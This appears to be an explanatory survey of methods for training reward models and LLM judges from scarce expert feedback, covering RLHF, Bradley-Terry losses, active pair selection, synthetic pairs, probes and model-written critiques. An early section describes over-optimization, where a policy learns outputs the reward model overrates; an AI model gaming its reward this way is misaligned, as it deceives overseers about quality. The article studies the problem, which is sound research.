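# Training reward models and LLM judges from limited feedback

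## What reward models and judges are, and why feedback runs short

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model, called the policy, which is trained to produce outputs with higher scores. Reward models matter most where no program can check an answer. Unit tests can show whether code works, and an answer key can show whether a sum is right, but the only standard for a short story, a treatment plan or a research proposal is the judgment of people who know the subject. A training run needs far more judgments than those people have time to give, so it uses the reward model's score, called the proxy reward, in place of the missing ones.

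### Training a policy on a learned reward

The best-known example of the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model's weights to make each next word of the example text more probable. When the example texts come from another, usually stronger, model, the procedure is called distillation. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt for about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings. In the last step, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.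 The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO shifted the policy towards answers that scored well. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Much recent work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization) in place of PPO. PPO uses an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, as Wu (2025) explains in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*. Suppose four stories on one prompt score 40, 50, 60 and 70. The average is 55, so their advantages (score minus average) are −15, −5, +5 and +15, which common versions then divide by the spread of the group. Training makes stories like the last two more likely and stories like the first two less likely. If the grader scores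 every story 20 points too high, the average also rises by 20 and the advantages don't change, but if it ranks the stories in the wrong order, training can favor the worse ones.

A policy trained this way earns higher scores, and at first its outputs also improve. But a reward model is most reliable on outputs like the ones it learned from, and as the policy changes, it starts producing outputs that the reward model overrates. Over-optimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while quality by the trusted standard falls, and it can begin early in training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, with the same model as grader. Scores from a stronger model, which served as the trusted standard, rose at first and then fell within a few hundred training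 steps. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against over-optimization with a penalty that grows as the policy's word probabilities drift away from those of the SFT model. The penalty slows the drift but does not correct the reward model.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models that output a single number rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength p, and the chance that A beats B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the modern form by writing each strength as e raised to a score r. Dividing top and bottom by the strength of A then leaves

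P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0. The gap of 1.0 means it assigns a probability of 0.73 to a person preferring A. The loss is 0.31 if the person preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.27. If the person preferred A and the gap were 3.0, the loss would be only 0.05, and the correction to the model would be smaller too. The model therefore learns almost nothing from a pair it already ranks correctly with high confidence, which matters when each pair is expensive.

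The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 1. Because the scores have no natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs until the contractors' own answers averaged zero. To build a reward model, engineers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number instead of predicting the next word. They usually make a single pass through the data, since a second pass tends to overfit. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled together all the pairs from their rankings, the model overfit in just one pass. Nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap too heavily to count as 36 separate judgments. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch solved the problem.

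### The forms an evaluator can take

The model just described is a scalar reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, with no written reasoning. A judge, also called a generative reward model, is a language model that evaluates responses by generating text. Under one widely copied prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the judge compares two answers for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, gives a short explanation, and ends with a letter for the better answer or for a tie. Some judges write only the verdict, and software can then use the probability of the verdict word as a score. Others write a critique first, and reasoning judges write an extended chain of reasoning before the verdict. Semi-scalar models combine the two approaches by writing a critique and producing a number from a separate layer.

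Evaluators also differ in how many responses they judge at a time. A pointwise evaluator scores each response separately, while a pairwise one picks the better of two. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies evaluators by both properties and examines what each combination can do.

| Evaluator | Output | Can it score a lone response? | Does running it again add anything? | Runs needed to compare ten responses |
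|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, pointwise | One number | Yes | No, the number stays the same | 10 |
| Judge, pointwise | Text containing a score | Yes | Yes, several scores can be added up | 10 |
| Judge, pairwise | Text naming the better response | No | Yes, several verdicts can be put to a vote | 45 |

The last column matters in practice for GRPO. *RewardAnything* (2025) points out that with ten outputs per prompt, a pairwise judge must make 45 comparisons for every prompt in every round of training. Pairwise judging may still be worthwhile, because *Omni-Reward* (2025) found it clearly more accurate than pointwise judging on a benchmark in which each comparison comes with its own written criteria. Listwise judges avoid these comparisons by ranking all the responses at once, but they can be erratic. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models cope with differing preferences,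 a large listwise judge picked the better response in 69.8% of pairs and a far smaller scalar model in 70.0%. But the judge scored 16% on ranking consistency, a measure of how stable the orderings were, compared with 58% for the scalar model.

A judge is not always better than a scalar model, but it is appealing when labels are few because a developer can describe what it should look for, whereas a scalar model has to infer the whole standard from its training pairs. *PaTaRM* (2025) calls scalar models highly data-hungry, citing one built on a strong recent base model that still lost to an older scalar model on a standard benchmark. Two such models differ in more than the amount of training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

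These evaluators all grade whole responses, whereas process reward models grade each step of a solution and require step-by-step labels, which are even more expensive.

### Why good feedback is scarce

Some judgments are expensive because few people can make them. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, on tasks that can take several hours each. Others are expensive because the work under review is long. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, specialists spent more than an hour on average on each comparison of finished work from their own occupations. Grading for *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can replicate machine-learning papers, took experts tens of hours per paper before its developers turned to a judge.

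Reinforcement learning multiplies these costs. When Ye and Benton trained directly on the scores of their stand-in expert, a strong language model, they used on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. At an hour each, grading that many would occupy 50 human specialists for a year and, at the oncologists' rate, cost $50 million. Even ordinary preference data is expensive. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000 and delivering data over about six weeks, with more of the early batches discarded than the later ones. Labels work best on outputs from the current family of models, so a developer can't buy one large set and use it for years.

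Each label also provides little information. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) uses this limit to prove how many comparisons a ranking must take. Ten responses can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so identifying one order takes at least 22 yes-or-no answers. A comparison provides the full bit only when both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If a reward model already gives A a 73% chance, as in the worked example, the label provides about 0.84 bits on average, even from a labeler who never errs.

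Real labelers make mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the GDPval specialists 71%. If two labelers make independent mistakes and each matches the intended judgment 84% of the time, they agree about 73% of the time, and each label carries a little over a third of a bit of information. This calculation assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every question, which is probably too optimistic. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models labelers who don't always notice what matters about the responses, and shows that on some questions their labels can carry no information about which response is better, even though those labels look like any others in the dataset.

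Developers discard some of the information in the feedback they collect. Labelers often rate how much better one response is on a five- or eight-point scale, and developers then reduce the rating to a win or loss. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) note that the standard Bradley-Terry setup cannot represent "tied" or "slightly better".

### Fewer labels, each worth more

People may be able to judge any single output of an AI system properly given enough time, but the system can produce too many for them to spend that long on each. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that this situation is more central to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise capable AI systems, than the one researchers often consider, in which no human can understand the outputs. With so many outputs, a developer has to decide how much human effort to spend on each,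 and that determines how subtle a fault the overseers can catch.

Shlegeris argued that how much to pay for a label depends on how much a model learns from it. If larger models learn more from each label, the best plan may be to collect far fewer labels than developers do today and spend far more on each. On this view, people who think about future oversight should imagine researchers who can produce a few labels themselves, slowly and at great expense. Slow labeling also creates a separate problem, because the policy may have changed by the time a label that takes weeks to produce arrives.

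Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested the trade-off between label quantity and quality on yes-or-no classification tasks. They priced a correct label at a notional $1 and an unreliable one, from a small language model, at $0.10, then fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on different mixtures of the two. With budgets of $64 or less, buying only unreliable labels worked best. A mixture worked best between roughly $250 and $500, and buying only correct labels worked best from about $1,000 upwards.

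Model size also mattered. On a multiple-choice exam, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, but the same numbers brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter model in the same family knew. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten labels. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, since GPT-4o-mini's earlier training may have made the exam unusually easy for it. The trend still fits Shlegeris's argument. Below some low budget threshold, though, many mediocre labels work better than a few excellent ones. Answering exam questions is also a very different task from grading research plans.

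### Where the missing information can come from

If a judge comes close to an expert's standard after a few hundred labels, it can't have learned all of that standard from the labels. The rest could have come from the base model's existing knowledge, a stronger teacher model, richer feedback on each example, or a better choice of examples.

The base model's knowledge is probably the largest source of information a judge can draw on. A language model has been trained on reviews, marked essays and arguments about quality in nearly every field, so a few labels may be enough to show which of the standards it already knows applies. Mallen and Belrose raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points at a fixed budget by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The quality of those examples hardly mattered, which suggests that they mostly drew out what the model already knew about the task. Some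 judges need only 70 preference pairs because they turn the pairs into written criteria, and they also rely on this knowledge. It helps least where the expert giving the labels disagrees with common opinion, and that disagreement may be why the expert was hired.

A stronger teacher model can supply labels or critiques in almost any quantity. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers did this in 2022 with a reward model that learned harmlessness from a language model's labels and helpfulness from human ones. However, the student learns the teacher's standard, and somebody still has to check that standard against the expert's. For GDPval, OpenAI trained an automated grader that agreed with the specialists 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with each other. Developers of the most capable models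 may also have no stronger teacher to use.

Richer feedback gets more out of each hour of an expert's time. Writing a comment takes a labeler only about three times as long as giving a preference, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024). In *LILO* (2025), where a language model helps search for the option that best suits a decision-maker, a single written statement could outperform 8 to 16 comparisons. If both figures held for the same task, an hour of writing would be worth about three to five hours of comparing, but nobody has shown that they do. By contrast, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) found that, in a dataset of preferences, scores and comments, the preference alone held most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined verdict. That verdict was itself a preference, so the test favoured preference labels. Comments did help explain the size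 of the scores and why annotators disagreed.

Choosing examples better means sending the expert only the cases the judge is likely to learn most from, such as those where it is least certain. The idea follows from the Bradley-Terry loss, but the gains so far look small. Choosing uncertain cases raised Mallen and Belrose's accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257 and made no difference at larger budgets. Ye and Benton tried picking the outputs on which their grader's scores varied most or were furthest from the expert's, but neither method produced a better grader than picking at random. The timing of feedback may matter more than which of the current outputs the expert sees, so Ye and Benton collect feedback during training, on whatever the policy has just begun to produce.

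## Getting more from a small set of comparisons

The simplest way to need fewer labels is to keep the standard method, with its preference pairs and scalar reward model, and learn more from each pair. But many different ways of judging responses fit a small set of pairs equally well. Suppose a developer has 20 labeled pairs, and the reward model can detect 1,000 features that have nothing to do with quality, such as which response has more commas. If the features are independent, about 20 of them will match the labels in at least 15 of the 20 pairs by chance. With 200 pairs, probably none would match at least 75% of the labels.

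Collecting more pairs doesn't remove a real correlation between preference and a feature such as length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates such features by editing responses, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases, and comparing how reward models and people react. It finds that the models rely too much on length, style and formatting, and traces this to patterns in their training pairs. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models do little better than chance in the hardest setting of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style. Correcting one feature at a time can introduce new errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two methods that weakened the link between reward and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer response.

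These shortcuts also make progress harder to measure. Much of the evidence on saving labels comes from RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether a reward model scores good responses above bad ones. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search of that benchmark for surface features that predict the correct answer. In the Focus subset, which tests whether a response sticks to the prompt, nine of the ten most predictive features were properties such as length and formatting rather than particular words. The Ties subset was also sensitive to length. A reward model can therefore gain some points on RewardBench 2 without getting better at recognizing quality.

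### Choosing which pairs to label

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compares nine ways of choosing which pairs to label, from random choice to active selection of the most informative pairs, within the same pipeline. For each prompt, 30 open language models each write a response. Several small networks on top of one frozen language model, together called an epistemic neural network, then each predict a reward for every response. The average of their predictions serves as the reward and the spread as the uncertainty. A selection rule picks two responses, a large language model labels which is better, and the small networks retrain on all the labels so far before the next batch of prompts.

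A reward model can score two responses equally because it was trained on too few labels to tell them apart, or because they are equally good. Another label is worth buying only in the first case. The spread in the small networks' scores helps distinguish the two cases, because networks trained on enough similar examples should agree even when the responses are close in quality.

Suppose the network scores response A at 2.0 ± 0.5, B at 1.8 ± 1.5 and C at −1.0 ± 0.2. A rule called InfoMax selects the pair whose win probability is most uncertain. Here that is A and B, because the chance that A wins could be anywhere from 14% to 90%. DeltaUCB, one of two rules that Melikidze and colleagues introduced, selects the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality. That is B and C, because B would beat C 99% of the time if B's score were at the top of its range and C's at the bottom.

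The researchers compared the rules by training a new reward model on each resulting dataset. They also trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The table shows some of the results, in points gained over the starting model.

| How the pair is chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Reward model on RewardBench 2 | DPO policy, average of four benchmarks |
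|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | +27.8 | +4.6 |
| Least certain pair (InfoMax) | 2 | +29.7 | +1.6 |
| Widest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | +33.9 | +12.0 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +31.8 | +11.1 |
| Always the same large and small model | 0 | +10.0 | +13.7 |

Labeling the least certain pairs was barely better than labeling at random on RewardBench 2, where Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 2 points as noise. Labeling the pairs with the widest plausible reward gap gained 6 points over random choice. A wide gap makes a wrong label less likely. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, training on a pair that a model already ranks with confidence has almost no effect on that model, but the final reward model starts from scratch, so it has not already learned to rank these pairs.

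Active selection saved many more labels when training policies than when training reward models. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 actively selected pairs beat 60,000 random ones. A reward model needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match one trained on 60,000 without active selection. A language model supplied all the labels, and most experts could supply far fewer than 40,000.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, help to explain why wide gaps work when labels are scarce. They study pairs made by sampling N responses, taking the best as the chosen one, and rejecting one of the others. In a simplified version of this setup, the gap between responses A and B in the reward that the model learns is, apart from a bounded term,

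N × log(F(A) / F(B))

where F is the share of sampled responses that score no higher. For responses at the 80th and 40th percentiles, this gives 1.4 when N is 2 and 11 when N is 16. A wider gap leaves more room for estimation error before the order flips. The cost is that nearly every comparison then involves one of the very best responses, so the data say little about how to rank the mediocre ones. That cost should matter more as labels become plentiful. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, ordinary pairs beat best-of-eight pairs by up to 10 percentage points.

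On real prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 worked as well as 8,192 ordinary pairs, but required generating twice as many responses. Pukdee and colleagues say the expert needs log₂ N comparisons to find the best response, or four for 16 responses, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes 15 matches. The 2,048 pairs would therefore require 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 they replace. The method saves expert time only if the expert can pick the best of 16 at a glance, which is plausible for images but much less so for research proposals. DeltaUCB avoids this problem because the network predicts where the wide gaps are and the expert judges only two responses.

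The last row of the table shows the risk of a wide gap. Always pairing a 32-billion-parameter model's response with a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, and labeling the larger model's response as better, requires no human or AI judgments. This method produced the best DPO policies but by far the worst reward models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) finds that in pairs built this way from Qwen and Gemma models, the difference in length alone is a trivial shortcut for predicting which response is labeled better. Even when lengths are similar, formatting can distinguish the two models. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn to recognize the larger model's style instead of better answers.

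Active selection also requires the expert to be available between rounds of training, which Mallen and Belrose consider a notable practical limitation. This limitation may matter less for judges than for scalar models, since Ye and Benton found that choosing informative samples did not improve their prompted judge.

### Using how clear each choice was

A labeler who picks A over B in two seconds and C over D after a minute has probably made one easy choice and one close call, but the Bradley-Terry loss treats them alike. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use signals such as response time to teach a reward model how far apart to score two responses. They first group the comparisons so that the signal means the same thing within each group. For response times, a group might contain one person's labels, because some people work faster than others. Within each group, they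 rank the comparisons from clearest to least clear and add a dummy entry at the bottom whose score gap is fixed at zero.

Training then makes that ranking more probable under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings. Let s₁ be the reward model's score gap (chosen minus rejected) for a clear comparison, and s₂ the gap for a close one. The probability of the correct ranking is

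P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

If the model assigns a gap of 1.7 to the clear choice and 0.5 to the close one, the loss (−log P) is 0.87. If it swaps the two gaps, the loss about doubles, to 1.76. The Bradley-Terry loss would be 0.64 in both cases. When a group contains only one comparison, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry, so a developer can also include pairs with no information about how strong the preference is.

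Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people labeled each pair of responses. The full training set had roughly 5,800 usable pairs. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one label per pair and repeated each run 30 times. These are the average scores on RewardBench 2.

| Sign of strength | 10% of the data | 50% | 100% |
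|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain Bradley-Terry) | 33.2 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| Agreement among the four labelers | 30.0 | 49.5 | 55.6 |
| Strength stated by the labeler | 31.1 | 46.2 | 53.2 |
| Response time | 29.6 | 40.2 | 47.2 |

With half the data, ranking the comparisons by agreement raised the score by 3.3 points, while ranking them by response time lowered it by 6. Ranking by response time did no better than ranking in random order, which scored 47.7 on the full set. The labelers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded time covered much more than the decision. In simulations where response times did reflect strength of preference, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data.

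Results also depend on the test. On held-out MultiPref pairs, again with half the data, accuracy was 71.2% for plain Bradley-Terry, 72.5% with response time and 75.4% with agreement. But training the Bradley-Terry model for two passes through the data instead of three raises its accuracy to 74.2%, which removes most of agreement's lead. The ranking loss appears to guard against overfitting even when the ranking contains little information.

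With agreement as the sign of strength, ResponseRank matched the full-data Bradley-Terry score on RewardBench 2 using about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four people's judgments, so it took nearly three times as many judgments in total. At 10% of the data, or about 580 pairs, which is closer to the number an expert could label, every sign of strength did worse on RewardBench 2 than using none. For a developer who already has several labels per pair, ResponseRank seems to be a good use of them. On the full set, ranking by agreement gained 3 points, while feeding the same agreement scores into the Bradley-Terry loss as probabilities gained only half a point.

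### Making artificial pairs from embeddings

Developers often stretch a small dataset by having a language model write more responses and another model label them. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, skip the writing and make new pairs out of embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text internally. Their method, LENS, has four steps:

1. A language model reads each labeled response with its prompt, and LENS stores the embedding from the last layer.
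2. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and to reconstruct it. An extra term in its loss pushes preferred and rejected responses apart.
3. LENS adds a little random noise to the compressed versions, keeps the most plausible results, and expands them back into full embeddings.
4. It pairs preferred embeddings with rejected ones, real and artificial alike, and trains a small reward network on all the pairs.

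Tao and colleagues started with 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt, then scoring the pick with a much stronger reward model from the Skywork series. The average score was 1.43 without artificial data, 1.94 when LENS expanded the dataset fourfold, and 2.20 with eightfold expansion. Writing and labeling new text raised the score of a fully fine-tuned reward model from 1.49 to 1.93 with eightfold expansion, and the whole process took 5.2 hours instead of 0.4. With only 100 real pairs, fourfold expansion raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93.

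LENS adds no new judgments to the data. Its gain comes from assuming that a response very close to a preferred one would also be preferred, and whether that holds depends on the details of the method. Adding noise directly to the embeddings, without the autoencoder, left the score almost unchanged at 1.46. Too much noise inside the autoencoder also removed most of the gain. Tao and colleagues prove that an artificial pair keeps the original pair's gap in quality, minus an amount that grows with the noise and the reconstruction error, so artificial pairs are most trustworthy when the original choice was clear. LENS also can't correct a shortcut in the original data. If the preferred responses in the original 1,000 pairs are mostly the longer ones, their artificial neighbors will probably resemble long responses too.

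### Letting a probe label the rest

Unlabeled pairs are usually easy to get, because a language model can generate them. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, use a few hundred human labels to label many such pairs automatically. They run each labeled response through a language model and record the model's activations, the values of its internal units, at the last word in three layers just past the middle. They then train a linear probe, which turns a weighted sum of those values into a probability, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. The probe scores both responses in each of up to 50,000 unlabeled pairs, and the higher-scoring one is marked as preferred. They train the policy directly on these pairs, so the probe is a very small scalar reward model used only for labeling.

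With 500 labels, the probes labeled 57% to 62% of HH-RLHF pairs correctly, not far below the rate of about 63% at which human annotators agree. Language models asked to judge the same pairs performed close to chance at every size up to 14 billion parameters. On Nectar, another preference dataset, the 14-billion-parameter model judged 90% of pairs correctly when asked, while a probe on a 0.6-billion-parameter model was right on 75%. When a capable model already shares the standard behind the labels, asking it is simpler and better than probing.

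Probing is more useful when the expert's standard is unusual. Using PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, Galatolo and Beloucif could separate chosen from rejected responses in the activations of models that had only been pretrained. Most or all of that separation disappeared after the developers' usual preference training. A developer whose expert disagrees with common taste may therefore get better results from probing the base model than its chat version.

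For each of five models, Galatolo and Beloucif used DPO to train one policy on 500 human-labeled pairs from HH-RLHF and another on 50,000 pairs labeled by a probe that had learned from the same 500. The policy trained on the probe's labels won more often in four of the five models. Its margin was wide for the largest model (47% of comparisons against 29%) and negligible for another (38.0% against 37.6%). It still won more often in four models when the other policy was trained on 1,000 human labels, but it lost in all five when the other policy had 2,500. The probe's 50,000 labels were therefore about as useful as 1,000 to 2,500 human labels.

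The training method made a large difference. DPO keeps widening the gap between the two responses in a pair, even if the label is wrong, while IPO, a variant, aims for a fixed gap. Policies trained on the probe's labels lost to policies trained on all 50,000 original HH-RLHF labels in all five models with DPO, but won in three of the five with IPO. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels.

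Their other results make that conclusion doubtful. On Nectar and on UltraFeedback, a third dataset, IPO policies trained on the probe's labels lost to those trained on random labels in all ten comparisons. If random labels work better than the probe's, a win over the original labels is weak evidence that the probe is good. With DPO, the probe's labels beat random ones in nine of the same ten comparisons. The DPO results are therefore better evidence that the probe learned something, even though they look less impressive.

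### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Unlike all these methods, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) relies on quantity. Its developers assembled 40 million preference pairs, kept 26 million after curation, and trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter one on average across seven benchmarks. People could not have carefully judged so many pairs, so human labelers checked quality at the start of the process, and language-model judges, guided by the human labels, did most of the judging.

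Careful curation can also beat active selection. When Melikidze and colleagues ran their pipeline on the 80,000 prompts of an earlier Skywork dataset, the original curated pairs produced better reward models than the actively selected ones. Two of the small-data results also depend on Skywork models. Tao and colleagues used one to score their picks, and Pukdee and colleagues used one to decide which responses were better. Their gains therefore show how well a small dataset can reproduce the judgments of a large general-purpose reward model, which can differ from an expert's. A developer can start from such a model and adjust it with expert labels, but where the expert departs from common taste, training on 26 million pairs that reflect common taste favors the wrong standard.

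Most developers can afford some of both kinds of label. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, the best mixture at a budget of $257 was about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones. They trained the model on the cheap labels first, then on the correct ones. The cheap labels improved the model until it had learned what it could from them. After that, a dollar spent on correct labels helped more. Mixing helped less when a better model supplied the cheap labels, because those labels worked well alone.

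These results probably overstate the value of cheap labels. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned the small model that supplied them on 8,000 correct examples, which they did not count towards the budget. A developer with only 500 expert judgments can't train a labeler that way and would have to use a probe like Galatolo and Beloucif's or a general-purpose model. A general-purpose model is likely to make consistent mistakes, such as preferring the longer response, and these don't cancel out over a thousand labels as random mistakes tend to.

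## Critiques written by models

A developer can use a language model to write a critique of each response for the reward model to read, rather than to label more pairs. The human label still determines which response should score higher, and the critique makes the reason easier to find. Two designs from 2024 showed how many labels this could save. Both used models that are now far behind the best ones, and later work has replaced parts of each.

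### Reading a critique before scoring

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, used 5,000 pairs of chatbot responses, each with one person's verdict. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model, the critic, reads a prompt and one response and writes a short paragraph on how helpful and correct the response is. The critic sees neither the other response nor the human label.
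2. The developer adds the critique to the end of the response.
3. A scalar reward model learns from the pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss, but each score now depends on the critique as well as on the prompt and response.
4. When a new response needs a score, the same critic first writes a critique of it.

None of these steps needs a new human label. But the critic has to run every time the reward model does, so a training run with 100,000 graded outputs also needs 100,000 critiques.

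The method can work because an ordinary scalar model has to do all its reasoning in a single pass through the network, as Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) point out in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*. Suppose a labeler prefers one of two programs because the other crashes on an empty list. To learn the right lesson from that label, a scalar model has to detect the bug internally and infer that the bug, rather than the comments or variable names, explains the choice. If the critique mentions the crash, the reward model only has to learn that a reported crash lowers the score. It can learn this from a few pairs and apply it to other programs.

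The knowledge about the crash comes from the critic's earlier training. The critique puts that knowledge into words, a form the reward model can use more easily. The critique adds no information about what the expert prefers, so it probably helps little when the expert cares about something the critic never mentions.

### The 40-to-1 estimate

Ye and colleagues tried six critics and trained reward models from three starting models. The table gives the percentage of pairs each reward model ranked correctly on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, weighting all 2,985 pairs equally. Command R is the 35-billion-parameter base model after further training by its developer, which included a large amount of preference data.

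| Starting model | No critiques | Critiques by LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Critiques by Command R | Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B base | 53 | 45 | 56 | 65 |
| Command 35B base | 63 | 64 | 67 | 75 |
| Command R 35B | 78 | 67 | 74 | 77 |

They then trained reward models on up to 200,000 plain pairs, meaning pairs without critiques. Even 200,000 plain pairs gave a worse reward model than 5,000 pairs with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, so each pair with a critique was worth at least 40 plain ones. The ratio was lower for weaker critics. 5,000 pairs with critiques by Command R+, a 103-billion-parameter model, matched about 90,000 plain pairs (18 to 1), and 5,000 with critiques by Command R or LLaMA2-70B-Chat matched about 62,000 (12 to 1).

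The critic doesn't have to be excellent. *CriticEval* (2024), a benchmark of critique quality, rates critiques from LLaMA2-70B-Chat as usually poor, yet they still helped the reward model. But critiques from the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family made the smallest reward model much worse.

The advantage of Command R+'s critiques was clearest between 5,000 and 50,000 pairs and had mostly disappeared by 200,000. It was also larger on reasoning problems and trick questions than on ordinary chat. Critiques helped only the two base models, and all six critics made the reward model that started from Command R less accurate.

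Given that last result, a developer who starts from a modern chat model shouldn't expect anything close to the estimated 40 to 1. On the same 5,000 pairs, Command R with no critiques scored 78%, while its base model with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques scored 75%, so choosing a better starting model helped more than adding the best critiques. The plain reward model was also easy to beat. On ordinary chat, the one trained from the 35-billion-parameter base picked the right response only 25% of the time, half the rate of a coin toss, and it needed many more pairs to recover.

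### One model that critiques and scores

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, did without an outside critic. In their method, Critic-RM, a single model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, writes the critiques and then learns from the best of them:

1. The model writes ten critiques of each response, each ending in a score from 1 to 10.
2. The developer averages the ten scores and keeps a pair only if the response that the human preferred has the higher average.
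3. The model refines the critiques that remain. In one version it summarizes the ten, which tends to preserve points that several of them share. In another it rates each critique, and the developer keeps the top two.
4. The model trains on two tasks together, writing the selected critiques and scoring responses.
5. In use, the model writes a critique of a new response and then outputs a number from a separate layer.

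Step 4 has to balance two tasks that need different amounts of training. Writing critiques improves with repeated practice on varied examples, whereas scoring tends to overfit after one pass through the data. Critic-RM therefore uses the loss

loss = λ × critique loss + (1 − λ) × Bradley-Terry loss

where the critique loss is lower when the model finds the selected critiques more probable. The weight λ stays at 1 for the whole first pass, so the model learns only to write critiques. During the second pass it falls steadily to 0.1, and scoring takes over. Keeping λ constant gave worse results, and so did learning to score first.

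Yu and colleagues trained Critic-RM and three alternatives on the same collection of human-labeled and synthetic pairs. One alternative was CLoud, by Ankner and colleagues, in which a model first learns to write critiques by copying those of a stronger model, then learns to score using its own critiques. These are the RewardBench scores after training on different shares of the data.

| Method | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
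|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, no critiques | 81.5 | 83.6 | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| Critique added to the response | 86.3 | 86.9 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| CLoud | 85.9 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, summarized critiques | 87.7 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, top-rated critiques | 87.5 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 |

Critic-RM's reported gains of 3.7% to 7.3% are relative increases and combine two comparisons. Critic-RM scored 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points higher than the scalar model and 5.5 to 6.4 points higher than a prompted judge with 405 billion parameters. On CrossEval, a benchmark unlike the training data, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than the scalar model but slightly lower than the prompted judge.

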